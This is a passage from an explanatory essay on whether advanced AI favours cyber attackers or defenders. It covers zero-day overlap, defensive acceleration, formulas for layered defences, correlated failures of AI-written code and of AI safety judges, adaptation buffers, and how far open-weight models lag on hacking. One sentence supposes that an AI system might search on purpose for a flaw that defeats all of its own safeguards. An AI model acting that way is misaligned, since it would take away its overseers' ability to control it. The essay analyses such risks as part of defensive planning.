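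But overlap also makes a lead more important. In that extreme case, the attacker's zero-days are the flaws it has found that the defender hasn't. If the attacker finds 80 flaws and the defender finds 20, the attacker has 60 zero-days. If those numbers are reversed, it has none. A defender with a slightly better model than its attackers would therefore be in an excellent position, while one with a slightly worse model would always have some flaws that its attackers knew about and it didn't.

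The formula also assumes that nobody adds new flaws. Real software changes constantly, and each update restarts the contest on a smaller scale. Defenders reach saturation only if they find flaws faster than programmers introduce them. If they can, Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence has a decisive advantage in the long run. The security expert Bruce Schneier has suggested that progress will eventually make it feasible to find and fix every flaw in a piece of software.

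Saturation is possible because a program has a finite number of flaws, but that number could be very large. Suppose that a program has 10,000 flaws and each side finds 100, with only one in common. The defender's work then removes that one flaw and leaves the attacker with 99 zero-days. Eric Rescorla, a computer security researcher, argued in 2005 that finding and fixing flaws achieves little because attackers are unlikely to have found the same flaws as defenders. The most sophisticated study that Garfinkel and Dafoe could find supported Rescorla, though not conclusively. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defensive work also achieves little at low levels of effort, but it achieves much more near saturation. So a defender who doesn't know how many flaws there are can't tell how close the turning point is.

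Finally, the formula assumes that returns to effort are linear, that finding a flaw is the same as fixing it, and that everyone who wants to fix the software acts as one defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe checked that the basic pattern still holds with diminishing returns. The other two assumptions make the defence look stronger than it is. A hospital that doesn't install a software company's repair is as exposed as before, and perhaps more so, since attackers can use the repair to locate the flaw.

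The changes discussed so far give people more of something they already have. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe call these changes quantitative and distinguish them from qualitative changes, which introduce a new kind of force. The first dreadnought, a large, heavily armed battleship, was a qualitative change, and the race between Britain and Germany to build more of them before the First World War was a quantitative one. Qualitative changes are much harder to forecast, because attackers and defenders have to discover by trial and error how to use the new weapon. Before 1914 most analysts failed to see that machine guns and barbed wire had made defence far stronger, and the years of trench warfare that followed surprised the countries involved.

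A jump in AI capability could be of either kind. A tool that finds ten times as many ordinary flaws fits the model fairly well. An AI that worked out a new way to break into computers would be more like the first dreadnought, and defenders couldn't use the formula to predict what to expect.

### The case for building defences first

If it matters so much whether protective technologies arrive before dangerous ones, people can try to influence the order. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this differential technology development, which means speeding up the protective technologies and slowing down the dangerous ones.

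In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the blockchain Ethereum, set out a programme for developing protective technologies. The essay answered a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had called for renewed enthusiasm about technology and rejected fear of new developments. Buterin shared much of the enthusiasm but wanted people to choose which technologies to accelerate, and to favour those that make it easier to protect things than to attack them. This approach is called defensive acceleration, or d/acc, where the "d" also stands for decentralisation and democracy.

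Buterin's best argument, made in *d/acc* (2025), is that a world that favours attackers always risks either a catastrophe or someone gaining lasting power over everyone else by offering to protect them. Spreading technology widely, regardless of whether it helps attackers, avoids rule by one group but leaves the risk of catastrophe. Giving one trusted group control over the dangerous technology has the opposite problem. Good defences that anyone can use would reduce both risks.

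Another practical advantage of the programme is that it doesn't require anyone to identify attackers in advance or persuade rival countries to hold back. Regulating every machine that can print DNA is hard, but if everyone could quickly get vaccines and treatments, starting a pandemic would be much harder whoever owned the machines. People who expect an attack to fail may also not attempt one. In the software example, defensive acceleration means making sure the defender gets the tool first, so that the attacker has 4 zero-days instead of 64.

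Someone has to pay for better defences, and Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, observes that safety is often a public good, which markets undersupply. A thief keeps what he steals, but a company that makes the whole internet safer captures little of the benefit.

It can also be hard to tell which technologies are defensive. In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) argue that advanced AI is mostly neutral, and that its effect depends on how people develop, release and control it. The same system can favour attack in one area and defence in another. They also think that attackers often have a natural advantage, since exploiting one weakness takes less planning and coordination than protecting everything. A tool that finds flaws is defensive only while the right people have it, so accelerating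 defence may in practice mean deciding who gets access.

### The objection that there are many balances

Critics of defensive acceleration argue, more basically, that there is no single balance between attack and defence for a technology to shift. Each balance is specific to an attacker, a defender and a goal, as Garfinkel and Dafoe also stress, and strengthening a defence in one conflict can make another worse.

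An invented example shows how. An exposed country has a mountainous rival. Attacking the rival would cost the exposed country three times what the rival spends on defence, a balance of 3:1. An attack in the other direction would cost the rival only a sixth of what the exposed country has to spend, a balance of 1:6. Multiplying the two gives a rough measure of whether the pair as a whole favours defence:

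$$\frac{3}{1} \times \frac{1}{6} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The product is below one, so attack has the advantage and both countries have some reason to strike first. The exposed country then builds enormous walls, which raise the 1:6 ratio to 1:1. The product rises to 3, and both countries now have more reason not to attack.

But a third country has a stock of contagious biological weapons. It has never used them against the exposed country, for fear that the disease would spread back to its own people. The walls reduce that fear by keeping people from crossing the border. If the balance in this second conflict falls to 1:50 as a result, the geometric mean of the two conflicts is

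$$\sqrt{3 \times \frac{1}{50}} \approx 0.24$$

or about 1:4. The country has built a purely defensive structure, and on this measure its surroundings now favour attack.

The numbers are arbitrary, and so is the choice to average the two conflicts, since one biological attack might matter more than any number of border wars. Walls would also do little to stop an airborne disease. But the mechanism is real, and missile defence is an example. Strategists have long worried that a country with a good missile shield could attack others without fearing retaliation, which gives its rivals a reason to build more missiles or strike before the shield is finished.

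Even a general shift towards defence might not help at every stage. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage, because peace then takes few arms to maintain. They do worse when attack has a large advantage, since war is likely, though it tends to be short and less destructive. They do worst in the middle, where they have to arm heavily to deter each other. In this model, a programme that reduced a large attacking advantage to a moderate one could leave both states worse off until it went further.

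These objections are strongest for rival governments, since any of them could be the attacker. They are much weaker for a hospital defending itself against a ransomware gang. The hospital won't attack anyone, so fixing its software doesn't threaten the gang. The gang may move on to a less protected hospital, which is a reason to protect both. The case for building defences first therefore largely holds for crime and terrorism, but competition between states calls for diplomacy as well.

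### The argument that the balance rarely moves

A different group of sceptics doubts that AI will upset the balance at all, because earlier technologies seldom did. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers have not overrun the world's computers, nor have defenders shut them out. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold, with no noticeable change in the number of biological attacks or the damage they do. The share of the world's population killed in war each year varied enormously between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-term trend, even though soldiers went from swords and horses to tanks and air strikes.

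One possible explanation is that attackers have to defend themselves too. Invaders must hold the land they take, and hackers must protect their own computers from the police and from each other. A technology that makes attacking easier therefore also makes it harder for attackers to keep what they gain.

War deaths are a poor measure of the balance, though, because leaders consider the available weapons when they decide whether to fight. If a new weapon makes war so destructive that governments avoid it, deaths may fall even though attacking has become easier. The balance has certainly shifted in particular cases. Cannons made castles obsolete, and machine guns and barbed wire stopped armies that would have broken through fifty years earlier. The record for states also leaves out the fact that one person with a modern rifle or explosives can kill far more people than one person with a sword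 could. This matters for AI because much of the concern is about what it would let small groups do.

The computing example is the most relevant and deserves some weight. Two sides can both become vastly more capable without either gaining much of an advantage, just as the attacker in the software example had 16 zero-days before the new tool and 16 once everyone had it. But the price of computing fell by about half every two years over half a century, and attackers and defenders could buy the same chips at the same time. Defenders had years to invent firewalls, automatic updates and spam filters as each new kind of attack appeared. The historical record is much less reassuring about an ability that arrives within months and reaches one side first.

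## Layered defences against more attacks and against more skilled attacks

In the software model above, one flaw the defender missed was enough to let an attacker in. Most organisations try not to depend on a single obstacle. Someone who steals a nurse's password may still have to get past a second login check, a firewall around the patient records and a program that raises an alarm when a user copies too many files. This approach is called defence in depth, and an attacker must get past every layer. If it works, a new attack that beats one layer does little harm, so layering is an obvious way to prepare for a jump whose details nobody can predict.

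A layered defence works far better against more attacks than against more skilled ones. AI can give attackers both advantages, because they can make more attempts by running cheap copies of an agent, and a more capable agent makes each attempt more likely to succeed.

### More attempts

Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, gives the chance of at least one breach as

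$$L = 1 - (1 - p^{n})^{N}$$

Here *p* is the chance that one layer fails, *n* is the number of layers and *N* is the number of independent attempts. An attempt succeeds only if every layer fails, which has probability *pⁿ*. The rest of the formula converts this into the chance that at least one of the *N* attempts succeeds, which is roughly *N* times *pⁿ* when it is small.

The number of attempts matters only if the attempts are independent. A worm usually tries the same trick every time, so a network that withstands it once will withstand it however often it is repeated. Lohn asks about AI agents inventive enough to make each attempt different.

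Even then, a few more layers can make up for a very large increase in attacks. If each layer fails 10% of the time, every extra layer makes an attempt ten times less likely to succeed, so six more layers cancel out a millionfold increase in attempts. Weak layers also work, but more of them are needed. With ten layers that each fail 43% of the time, five attackers have about a 0.1% chance of causing a breach. Keeping the risk that low against five million attackers takes 27 layers.

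### Better attempts

The picture changes if the number of attempts stays at a million and the attackers become more skilled.

| Chance that one layer fails | Chance of a breach with 10 layers | Layers needed to bring it down to 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% | 10 |
| 20% | 10% | 15 |
| 30% | 99.7% | 20 |
| 50% | almost 100% | 34 |
| 70% | almost 100% | 65 |

Skill matters so much because it helps the attacker at every layer. An attacker who becomes twice as likely to beat each of ten layers becomes 1,024 times as likely to beat them all. Without the added skill, the attacker would need about a thousand times as many attempts to get the same effect.

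Layers in effect add steps to an attack, so the threshold effect described earlier for long tasks applies here too. The layers can stop almost every attack and then fail after the attacker improves only modestly.

AI may improve more against some layers than others. If a new model could bypass three of the ten layers and did no better than before against the rest, the chance of a breach would be about 10%. If it could bypass four, the chance would be 63%, and with five a breach would be almost certain.

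Defenders can respond by adding layers, but going from 10 to 34 is expensive, and layers get in the way of ordinary work. If each layer wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate actions, 10 layers block about 10% of them and 34 block about 29%. AI could reduce these errors by checking alarms that staff have no time to look at.

Defenders who improve benefit just as much from the formula. If they halve each layer's chance of failing, from 10% to 5%, the chance of a breach falls from one in 10,000 to one in 160,000, without any new layers.

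### Attackers who learn

In this formula, a failed attempt teaches the attacker nothing. Lohn also models attackers who, once they have beaten a layer, can beat it every time. Each layer then falls eventually, and the defender has to catch the attacker before the last one does. If defenders notice each attempt with probability *d* and there are *A* attackers, the chance of at least one undetected breach is

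$$L = 1 - \left(1 - (1-d)^{\,n(1-p)/p}\right)^{A}$$

Lohn's example has 15 layers that each take 20 attempts to break on average, a 5% chance of detection per attempt, and 100,000 attackers. At each layer 19 attempts fail before one succeeds, or 285 failures in all. An attacker makes that many failed attempts undetected about once in 2.2 million campaigns, so the chance that at least one of the 100,000 attackers gets through is about 4%. The table shows the effect of changing one number.

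| Change | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Twice as many attackers | 9% |
| Ten times as many attackers | 36% |
| 15 attempts to break a layer instead of 20 | 88% |
| 10 attempts instead of 20 | almost 100% |
| 40 attempts instead of 20 | about 1 in 100 million |
| 10% chance of detection instead of 5% | about 1 in 100 million |
| 30 layers instead of 15 | about 1 in 50 million |

Three more layers would more than make up for ten times as many attackers. If attackers needed half as many attempts per layer, the defender would need 32 layers to get back to 4%. In the extreme case, where each layer stops only the first attempt, about one attacker in five would get through all 15 layers unnoticed.

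The 4% figure assumes that every attacker needs the average number of attempts to break a layer. But some of the 100,000 attackers will be lucky and break one on the second or third try. If the number of attempts varies by chance, the probability of a breach with 15 layers rises to about 99%, and the defender needs 22 layers to bring it back to 4%. The general pattern still holds, but 15 layers would not be a safe number to plan around.

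Attackers can also gain by moving faster. Suppose each layer delays an attacker for as long as defenders take, on average, to notice an intruder. With ten such layers, 1,000 attackers together have about a 4% chance of a breach. If the attackers become twice as fast and the defenders don't, a breach is almost certain. If both sides become twice as fast, each attack is as likely to succeed as before, but attackers can fit more attacks into a month. Lohn points out that defenders can also slow attackers down by requiring a person to approve risky actions or by limiting how fast anyone can move files.

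### Flaws that several layers share

All these figures assume that layers fail independently. Lohn (2019), in *Defense in Depth*, relaxes this with a dependence factor, *f*, which makes each further layer *f* times as likely to fail once the others have failed:

$$L = 1 - (1 - f^{\,n-1}p^{n})^{N}$$

With ten layers that each fail 10% of the time and a million attempts, the chance of a breach is about 0.01% if the layers fail independently. If each layer after the first is twice as likely to fail once the earlier ones have failed, the chance rises to about 5%. Each new layer then cuts the risk by a factor of five instead of ten, so four more layers bring it back below 0.01%. Layering still works under this kind of dependence, but it takes more layers.

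A single flaw that defeats every layer is much worse. A company might buy ten security products that all trust the same login service, so that anyone who breaks into the service can switch them all off. If *c* is the chance that such a flaw exists and that somebody uses it, then

$$L = c + (1-c)\left[1 - (1 - p^{n})^{N}\right]$$

However many layers the company adds, the risk can't fall below *c*. If *c* is 1%, the ten layers in the earlier example give a total risk of 1.01%, and a hundred layers would still leave 1%. Making one layer independent of the login service would reduce the risk much more than adding layers, because the flaw would then no longer open every layer.

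In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) give the two extremes for ten safety measures that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten measures will fail together once in ten billion cases. If the measures always fail in the same cases, having ten is no better than having one.

More attempts can also make a shared flaw more dangerous. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of finding it, a million attempts have a 63% chance of finding it. An AI system that targets its own safeguards might search for such a flaw on purpose.

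### When AI builds the layers

Defenders may increasingly use AI to write, run and test their defences, so it matters how often AI systems make the same mistakes. People do this too. In a 1986 experiment, 27 programmers worked separately from the same specification, and their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, which wrote 48 working programs in three programming languages using models from several companies. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times in a million random inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake of using the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.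 Switching to another company's model did not reliably help, because the difficulty lay in the task.

Redundancy still helped. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs and a majority vote among three failed on 131. But the worst group of three failed on 419, which could happen if at least two of its programs made the same mistakes. Voting can remove an error only if most of the programs in the group don't make it.

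Relying on a single model makes the overlap worse. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among the programs gave less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% of it when one model had written all the programs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how this could weaken security. If similar models write, guard and test software, they may all miss some of the same flaws.

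Layers seem to protect better together when they work in different ways. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) studied checks that decide whether an AI agent's next action is safe. Two AI judges together gave much less protection than two independent layers would, while an AI judge combined with a set of fixed rules came close to that level. But the rules missed about half of the dangerous actions in an area they did not target, so each layer also has to be effective in its own right.

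A defender who upgrades every layer to the best available model could make each layer stronger but also make the layers more likely to share the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

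These experiments measured ordinary mistakes. Nobody adapted their attacks to find weaknesses that the layers shared, as a determined attacker would, so the results probably understate the danger.

A jump in capability can cause several defences to fail together. Dung and Mai compare seven ways of making AI systems safe and judge that extreme or sudden progress could defeat at least four of them. For example, using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one may stop working if the new model is too far ahead of its supervisor. They call the comparison exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than tests, but it is a reason not to count these methods as separate layers against a jump.

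When many organisations rely on the same model, a problem with that model can affect all of them. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) applies ideas from banking regulation to a large group of agents built on one model. Suppose each agent's own mistakes cause an average loss of 1, and 1% of the time a bad update hits all the agents and causes a loss of 100 each. The average loss per agent is then 2, but in the worst 5% of cases it averages 21, however many agents there are. Without the shared update, the average loss would be close to 1 even in the worst 5% of cases.

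Nagaraj and Lee also find that detection after the fact doesn't lower the risk of irreversible harm. In their basic model, that risk falls only if the agents lose the dangerous ability or fewer of them are exposed to the same failure. Even agents that run on different models can fail together if they copy each other more under stress.

### Sharing warnings without sharing flaws

Correlation can also help defenders, provided that what their systems have in common is information. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models a defender who has to watch many attack surfaces, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts, with a limited capacity to examine warning signs. If the defender splits that capacity evenly, then at the start of the arms race the effect of a little more attacking AI, divided by the effect of a little more defensive AI, is

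$$R = r \times \frac{m}{1 + \gamma(m-1)}$$

Here *m* is the number of surfaces, *r* is the ratio for a single surface, and *γ* measures how much a warning on one surface helps on the others, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). If *r* is 0.5, defence has the advantage on one surface. With ten surfaces and no sharing (*γ* = 0), *R* rises to 5 and the attacker has the advantage. If *γ* is 0.5, *R* is 0.9, and with full sharing it returns to 0.5, the value for a single surface.

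This advantage can shrink. In Bono's model, attackers also use AI to make the defender's tools less effective, and they gain more from doing so as the defender invests more. Shared warnings don't prevent a break-in through a trusted supplier, though they can help defenders notice what the intruder does next.

Bono expects organisations to share too little, because shared warnings are a public good. If they all bought the same monitoring system, which might be the easiest solution, they would share its flaws as well as its warnings. Together with Nagaraj and Lee's result, this is a reason for organisations to pool their warnings but use different systems to act on them.

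### How much depends on the assumptions

The formulas of Lohn, Bono, and Nagaraj and Lee are models whose main quantities nobody has measured on a real network under attack by AI. Small errors in those quantities can greatly change the estimated risk. If a hospital believed that each of its ten layers failed 10% of the time, but the true figure was 20%, it would underestimate the risk from a million attempts about a thousandfold, so it could not use the formula to decide how many layers to buy.

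Some of the simplifications favour the attacker. Lohn gives every layer the same strength, which is the worst case for the defender at a given average failure rate. For example, one perfect layer and one useless layer fail 50% of the time on average, but together they stop every attack. The model of attackers who learn also leaves out repairs made after one attacker is caught, which may stop others. And if the attackers all use the same AI model, they may keep trying the same things, so a million attempts would be equivalent to far fewer independent ones.

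Other simplifications favour the defender. Lohn assumes that attackers keep what they learn to themselves for fear of alerting defenders. This is plausible for rival criminals but much less plausible for a swarm of agents working together. If 285 agents each made one attempt and passed on the result, catching one might reveal only a small part of the attack.

The conclusion that skill matters more than numbers holds under most of these changes, because skill still helps an attacker at every layer. It fails when a single flaw opens every layer, since an attacker who knows the flaw needs neither skill nor numbers. Adding layers is also no longer guaranteed to help in that case.

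The models also leave out how long defenders would take to catch up with better attackers. If attackers needed half as many attempts per layer and defenders doubled their chance of detecting each one, Lohn's formula would give a breach chance of about 6%, close to the original 4%. But until the defenders improved too, a breach would be almost certain.

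## How much time defenders have before a capability spreads

Defenders can catch up with better attackers if they start early enough. They often have some time, because the most advanced AI capabilities usually appear first at the few companies that can afford the largest training runs. But a capability gets cheaper once it exists, so more and more people can get hold of it.

### Why a capability gets cheaper

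In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain such falls by two trends. Chips perform more calculations per dollar, and better algorithms need fewer calculations for the same result. In their notation, an investment of *i* dollars buys performance

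$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

Hardware determines how many calculations a dollar buys, and algorithms determine how much performance those calculations produce. AI chips doubled their calculations per dollar about every two years, while image-recognition algorithms halved the number of calculations they needed every nine months. Together, these rates halve the cost of a given result about every six and a half months.

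Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of this progress. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given sum buys a better model, so the richest developers reach new levels while everyone else is catching up with the old ones.

Suppose that at first only a company spending $1 billion can train a model that breaks into well-protected networks. If the cost halves every six and a half months, a firm with $10 million can train one after about three and a half years, and a hobbyist with $10,000 after nine. By then the first company, if it still spends $1 billion, will have a much more capable model.

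Capabilities spread much faster than others can train their own models, because most people use models that someone else trained. If one well-funded developer publishes its model's weights, anyone can get the capability that same day. Spies or criminals may also steal the weights. Defenders have only until the capability spreads by the quickest of these routes.

### When the leader can protect everyone

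A company with the best model can use it to protect people against weaker ones, for example by finding flaws in widely used software and getting them fixed before a weaker model can find them. This works best when the company is far ahead of the attacker. It has a large lead over a lone criminal, but a much smaller one over an authoritarian state that trains its own models.

The lead can also shrink when a task leaves little room for improvement. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a more accurate one is now hardly more useful, and latecomers have caught up. Even when models can barely improve at a task, the leader can still run more copies of its model than anyone else.

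Being ahead helps defenders less where attack is much easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable model of proteins may not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one. Biology is also an exception to the rule that the biggest spenders get new capabilities first. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing power of GPT-3, a language model from the same year.

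Even when the leader could protect everyone, governments may have to pay for it, because markets provide too little of this kind of protection. An AI system that defends a power grid may also need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without waiting for a person, which is dangerous if the system is hard to control.

### The adaptation buffer

Defenders get the time between when people learn that a capability is coming and when it becomes widely available. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*.

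Toner distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is the most capable models at any given time. Training them always takes enormous computing clusters, so governments have only a few developers to watch. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack the American power grid. That ability may need a world-class cluster at first, but within a couple of years it may run on a gaming computer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an even shorter lag. Its researchers found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year or less.

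Misuse requires only a fixed level of capability. A terrorist who can use a model to shut down a power grid can still do so after better models exist. Toner compares controlling such an ability to controlling nuclear weapons if a bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would start by monitoring a few enrichment plants and end up monitoring anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains a little uranium. She therefore opposes trying to stop the spread permanently, though others disagree, and wants society to use the buffer before a capability spreads to prepare. Much of this preparation, such as stockpiling protective equipment or planning how to recover from a large cyberattack, needs no AI.

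Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying its end, which most leading companies now do by keeping their newest models private for a while. Researchers can also lengthen it by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier, so that it starts sooner. Toner gives the example of uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a biological weapon. A month of earlier warning helps defenders as much as a month of delay, if they act on it.

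Toner admits that the strategy could fail. If several new kinds of threat arrived within a few years, amid economic and geopolitical turmoil, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." Even a single threat could do huge damage if the buffer were very short or the necessary changes very hard to make.

She also leaves loss of control out of the argument, because people have long experience with the misuse of new tools but none with machines more capable than themselves. A simpler reason the argument doesn't cover loss of control is that a misaligned AI has its abilities from the day its developer trains it, so defenders get no period in which the capability exists but the adversary lacks it.

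### A test of timing

The buffer gives a simple test. A defence arrives in time only if

$$T_{\text{develop}} + T_{\text{deploy}} < B$$

where *B* is the length of the buffer, and the other two terms are the time it takes to develop the defence and to get it to everyone who needs it.

Imagine that in January a company finds that its unreleased model can break into a type of computer system used by both a cloud service and a hospital. Anyone will be able to download an equally capable model in July, so the buffer is six months. The cloud service needs two weeks to write and test a repair and two more to install it on all its servers. It finishes in February with five months to spare.

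The hospital has 400 scanners and other machines that contain the vulnerable system, and their manufacturers no longer repair the software. The hospital replaces the machines at a steady pace over two years. It has replaced 100 by July, and it replaces the last one a year and a half after the capability became public.

The table shows how much the hospital would gain from buffers of different lengths. The last column adds up the months that each old machine stays in use after the capability spreads.

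| Buffer | Old machines left when the capability spreads | Machine-months of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 4,800 |
| 6 months | 300 | 2,700 |
| 12 months | 200 | 1,200 |
| 18 months | 100 | 300 |
| 24 months | 0 | 0 |

A six-month buffer fails the test, but it cuts the exposure by almost half, and another six months would more than halve what remains. These figures assume the hospital starts on the first day. If it spends those six months getting a budget approved, it will be no better off than with no buffer. The figures are also based on the number of machines, not the number of break-ins. If one old scanner is enough to let an intruder into the whole network, the risk may stay high until nearly all the old scanners are gone.

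A software repair protects users only once they have received it. People often underestimate how long a defence takes to deploy because they think of a flaw as fixed once someone has written the repair. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) studied security repairs that the developers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet sent to users. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned such repairs into attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 per release. The attacks needed only one click from the victim.

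### When the warning comes too late

The example assumes that the company discovers the capability immediately. If its tests miss it until April, the buffer is only three months. The cloud service still finishes in time, but the hospital has 350 old machines left in July. Forecasts can be wrong by more than three months. Most forecasters predicted that AI agents would reach one of METR's time-horizon milestones about eight months later than they did, an error longer than the whole buffer in the example.

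Sometimes defenders may have no buffer. Toner mentions that someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Those models would be on thousands of computers, so the capability would spread as fast as people could read about the technique. Even the cloud service would be exposed for the month it needed to prepare its repair.

The buffer can also be negative. Suppose a hostile government's hackers had the capability in November, but the company's tests didn't reveal it until January. The cloud service would already have been exposed for two months when it heard the news, and it would stay exposed for another month until the repair was in place. Even the fastest new defence would have come too late. The service would have to rely on its existing protections, and after the repair it would still have to look for intruders who had got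 in earlier.

How much time defenders have depends on the attacker. Petty criminals may not get the capability until someone releases a cheap open-weight model that has it. A state that steals the weights gets it immediately, and the developer may not notice the theft. The state might use the capability sparingly, since each attack risks revealing it, but defenders such as hospitals can't count on that.

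### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

A defender who can't install the best protection in time may be able to take a quicker measure. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm from a capability without changing the capability itself or how far it spreads. It divides adaptation into avoidance, which makes a harmful use less likely; defence, which makes that use less likely to succeed; and remedy, which limits the damage if it succeeds.

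One of the paper's examples is a criminal who uses AI to write phishing emails tailored to individual employees. Suppose the employees work for an arms manufacturer, and the criminal hopes to steal a weapon design and sell it to a foreign government.

The company can try to avoid the attack by making its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and governments can discourage such attacks with a credible threat of punishment. To defend against emails that do arrive, the company can train staff to recognise them, install tools that flag suspicious messages, and let only a few people open the most sensitive files, each time with a colleague's approval. If the criminal steals the files anyway, false documents mixed in with the real ones can leave the buyer unsure which to trust. The government can also make working for the buyer less attractive to the people who worked on a weapon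 design, since the design is hard to use without their know-how.

These measures take very different amounts of time. The company could take its staff directory offline in an afternoon, but new rules about who can open which files might take months to agree. The hospital can't replace 400 machines in six months, but it might move them to a separate network within weeks and practise treating patients without them. However, a scanner cut off from the main network can't easily send images to a specialist elsewhere.

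Bernardi and colleagues offer their examples to prompt ideas and make no claim about how well each would work. They describe adaptation as a cycle in which people identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out, check the results and begin again. Measures against smoking took decades to put in place after the harm was widely understood. A six-month buffer may be too short to complete even one cycle, and the first failure may do irreversible damage.

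### How far behind open-weight models are

The best available measure of how much time defenders have is how long open-weight models take to match closed models, which people can use only through their developers. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average lag in general ability of four months between January and May 2026. For each day, Edwards and Emberson took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. By this method, an open-weight model can count as a match even if its score is slightly lower. When they required it to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months.

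In early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind the frontier, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026).

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models at hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On short hacking tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it got about as far as a model almost seven months older. CAISI (2026), a US government body that tests AI, also put GLM-5.2 four months behind on hacking, but six months behind overall. In October, Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months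 behind on cyber*, found that the later GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind.

The newest estimate, from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026), is that the gap has broadly held. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. On three new simulated networks, the model did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. If the hospital in the example had started replacing its machines when Mythos 5 came out, it would have replaced about a fifth of them by the time anyone could download a model that performed as well on those tests.

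The lag can be much longer for a particular dangerous skill. In 41 attempts at a test of exploit-writing, the previous Kimi model, K3, made no working attack of the most serious kind, which lets an intruder run any program on the victim's computer. The best hacking models succeeded in 20 out of 41 on average, according to NIST, the US standards agency. Developers can cheaply train a model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 lags in hacking because Anthropic's classifiers block the most advanced hacking answers, leaving few to copy. If this is right, safeguards on closed models also delay the spread of dangerous skills to open ones.

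An open-weight developer can also weaken a model's dangerous skills before releasing it. Moonshot said it deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). AISI's results suggest that the model kept a good deal of hacking ability.

### Chinese models in American companies

Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and American companies already use them. In April, the Republican chairs of two US House committees opened an investigation into the security risks (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, 2026). They wrote first to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They charged, among other things, that building products on Chinese models threatens critical infrastructure. The investigation was continuing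 at the end of July (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks*, 2026).

Anysphere used one of Moonshot's Kimi models to build Composer 2, a Cursor product, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. Airbnb said its AI ran overwhelmingly on American models, and that it used a limited number of Chinese models only through approved American providers.

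If someone found a serious flaw in a widely used Chinese model, the companies relying on it might need much longer to replace it than attackers needed to exploit the flaw. But stopping American companies from using Chinese models would not give defenders more time before a dangerous capability spreads, because criminals could still download the models. That time depends more on when Moonshot, Z.ai and a few similar companies publish their weights.

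### What the lag measures

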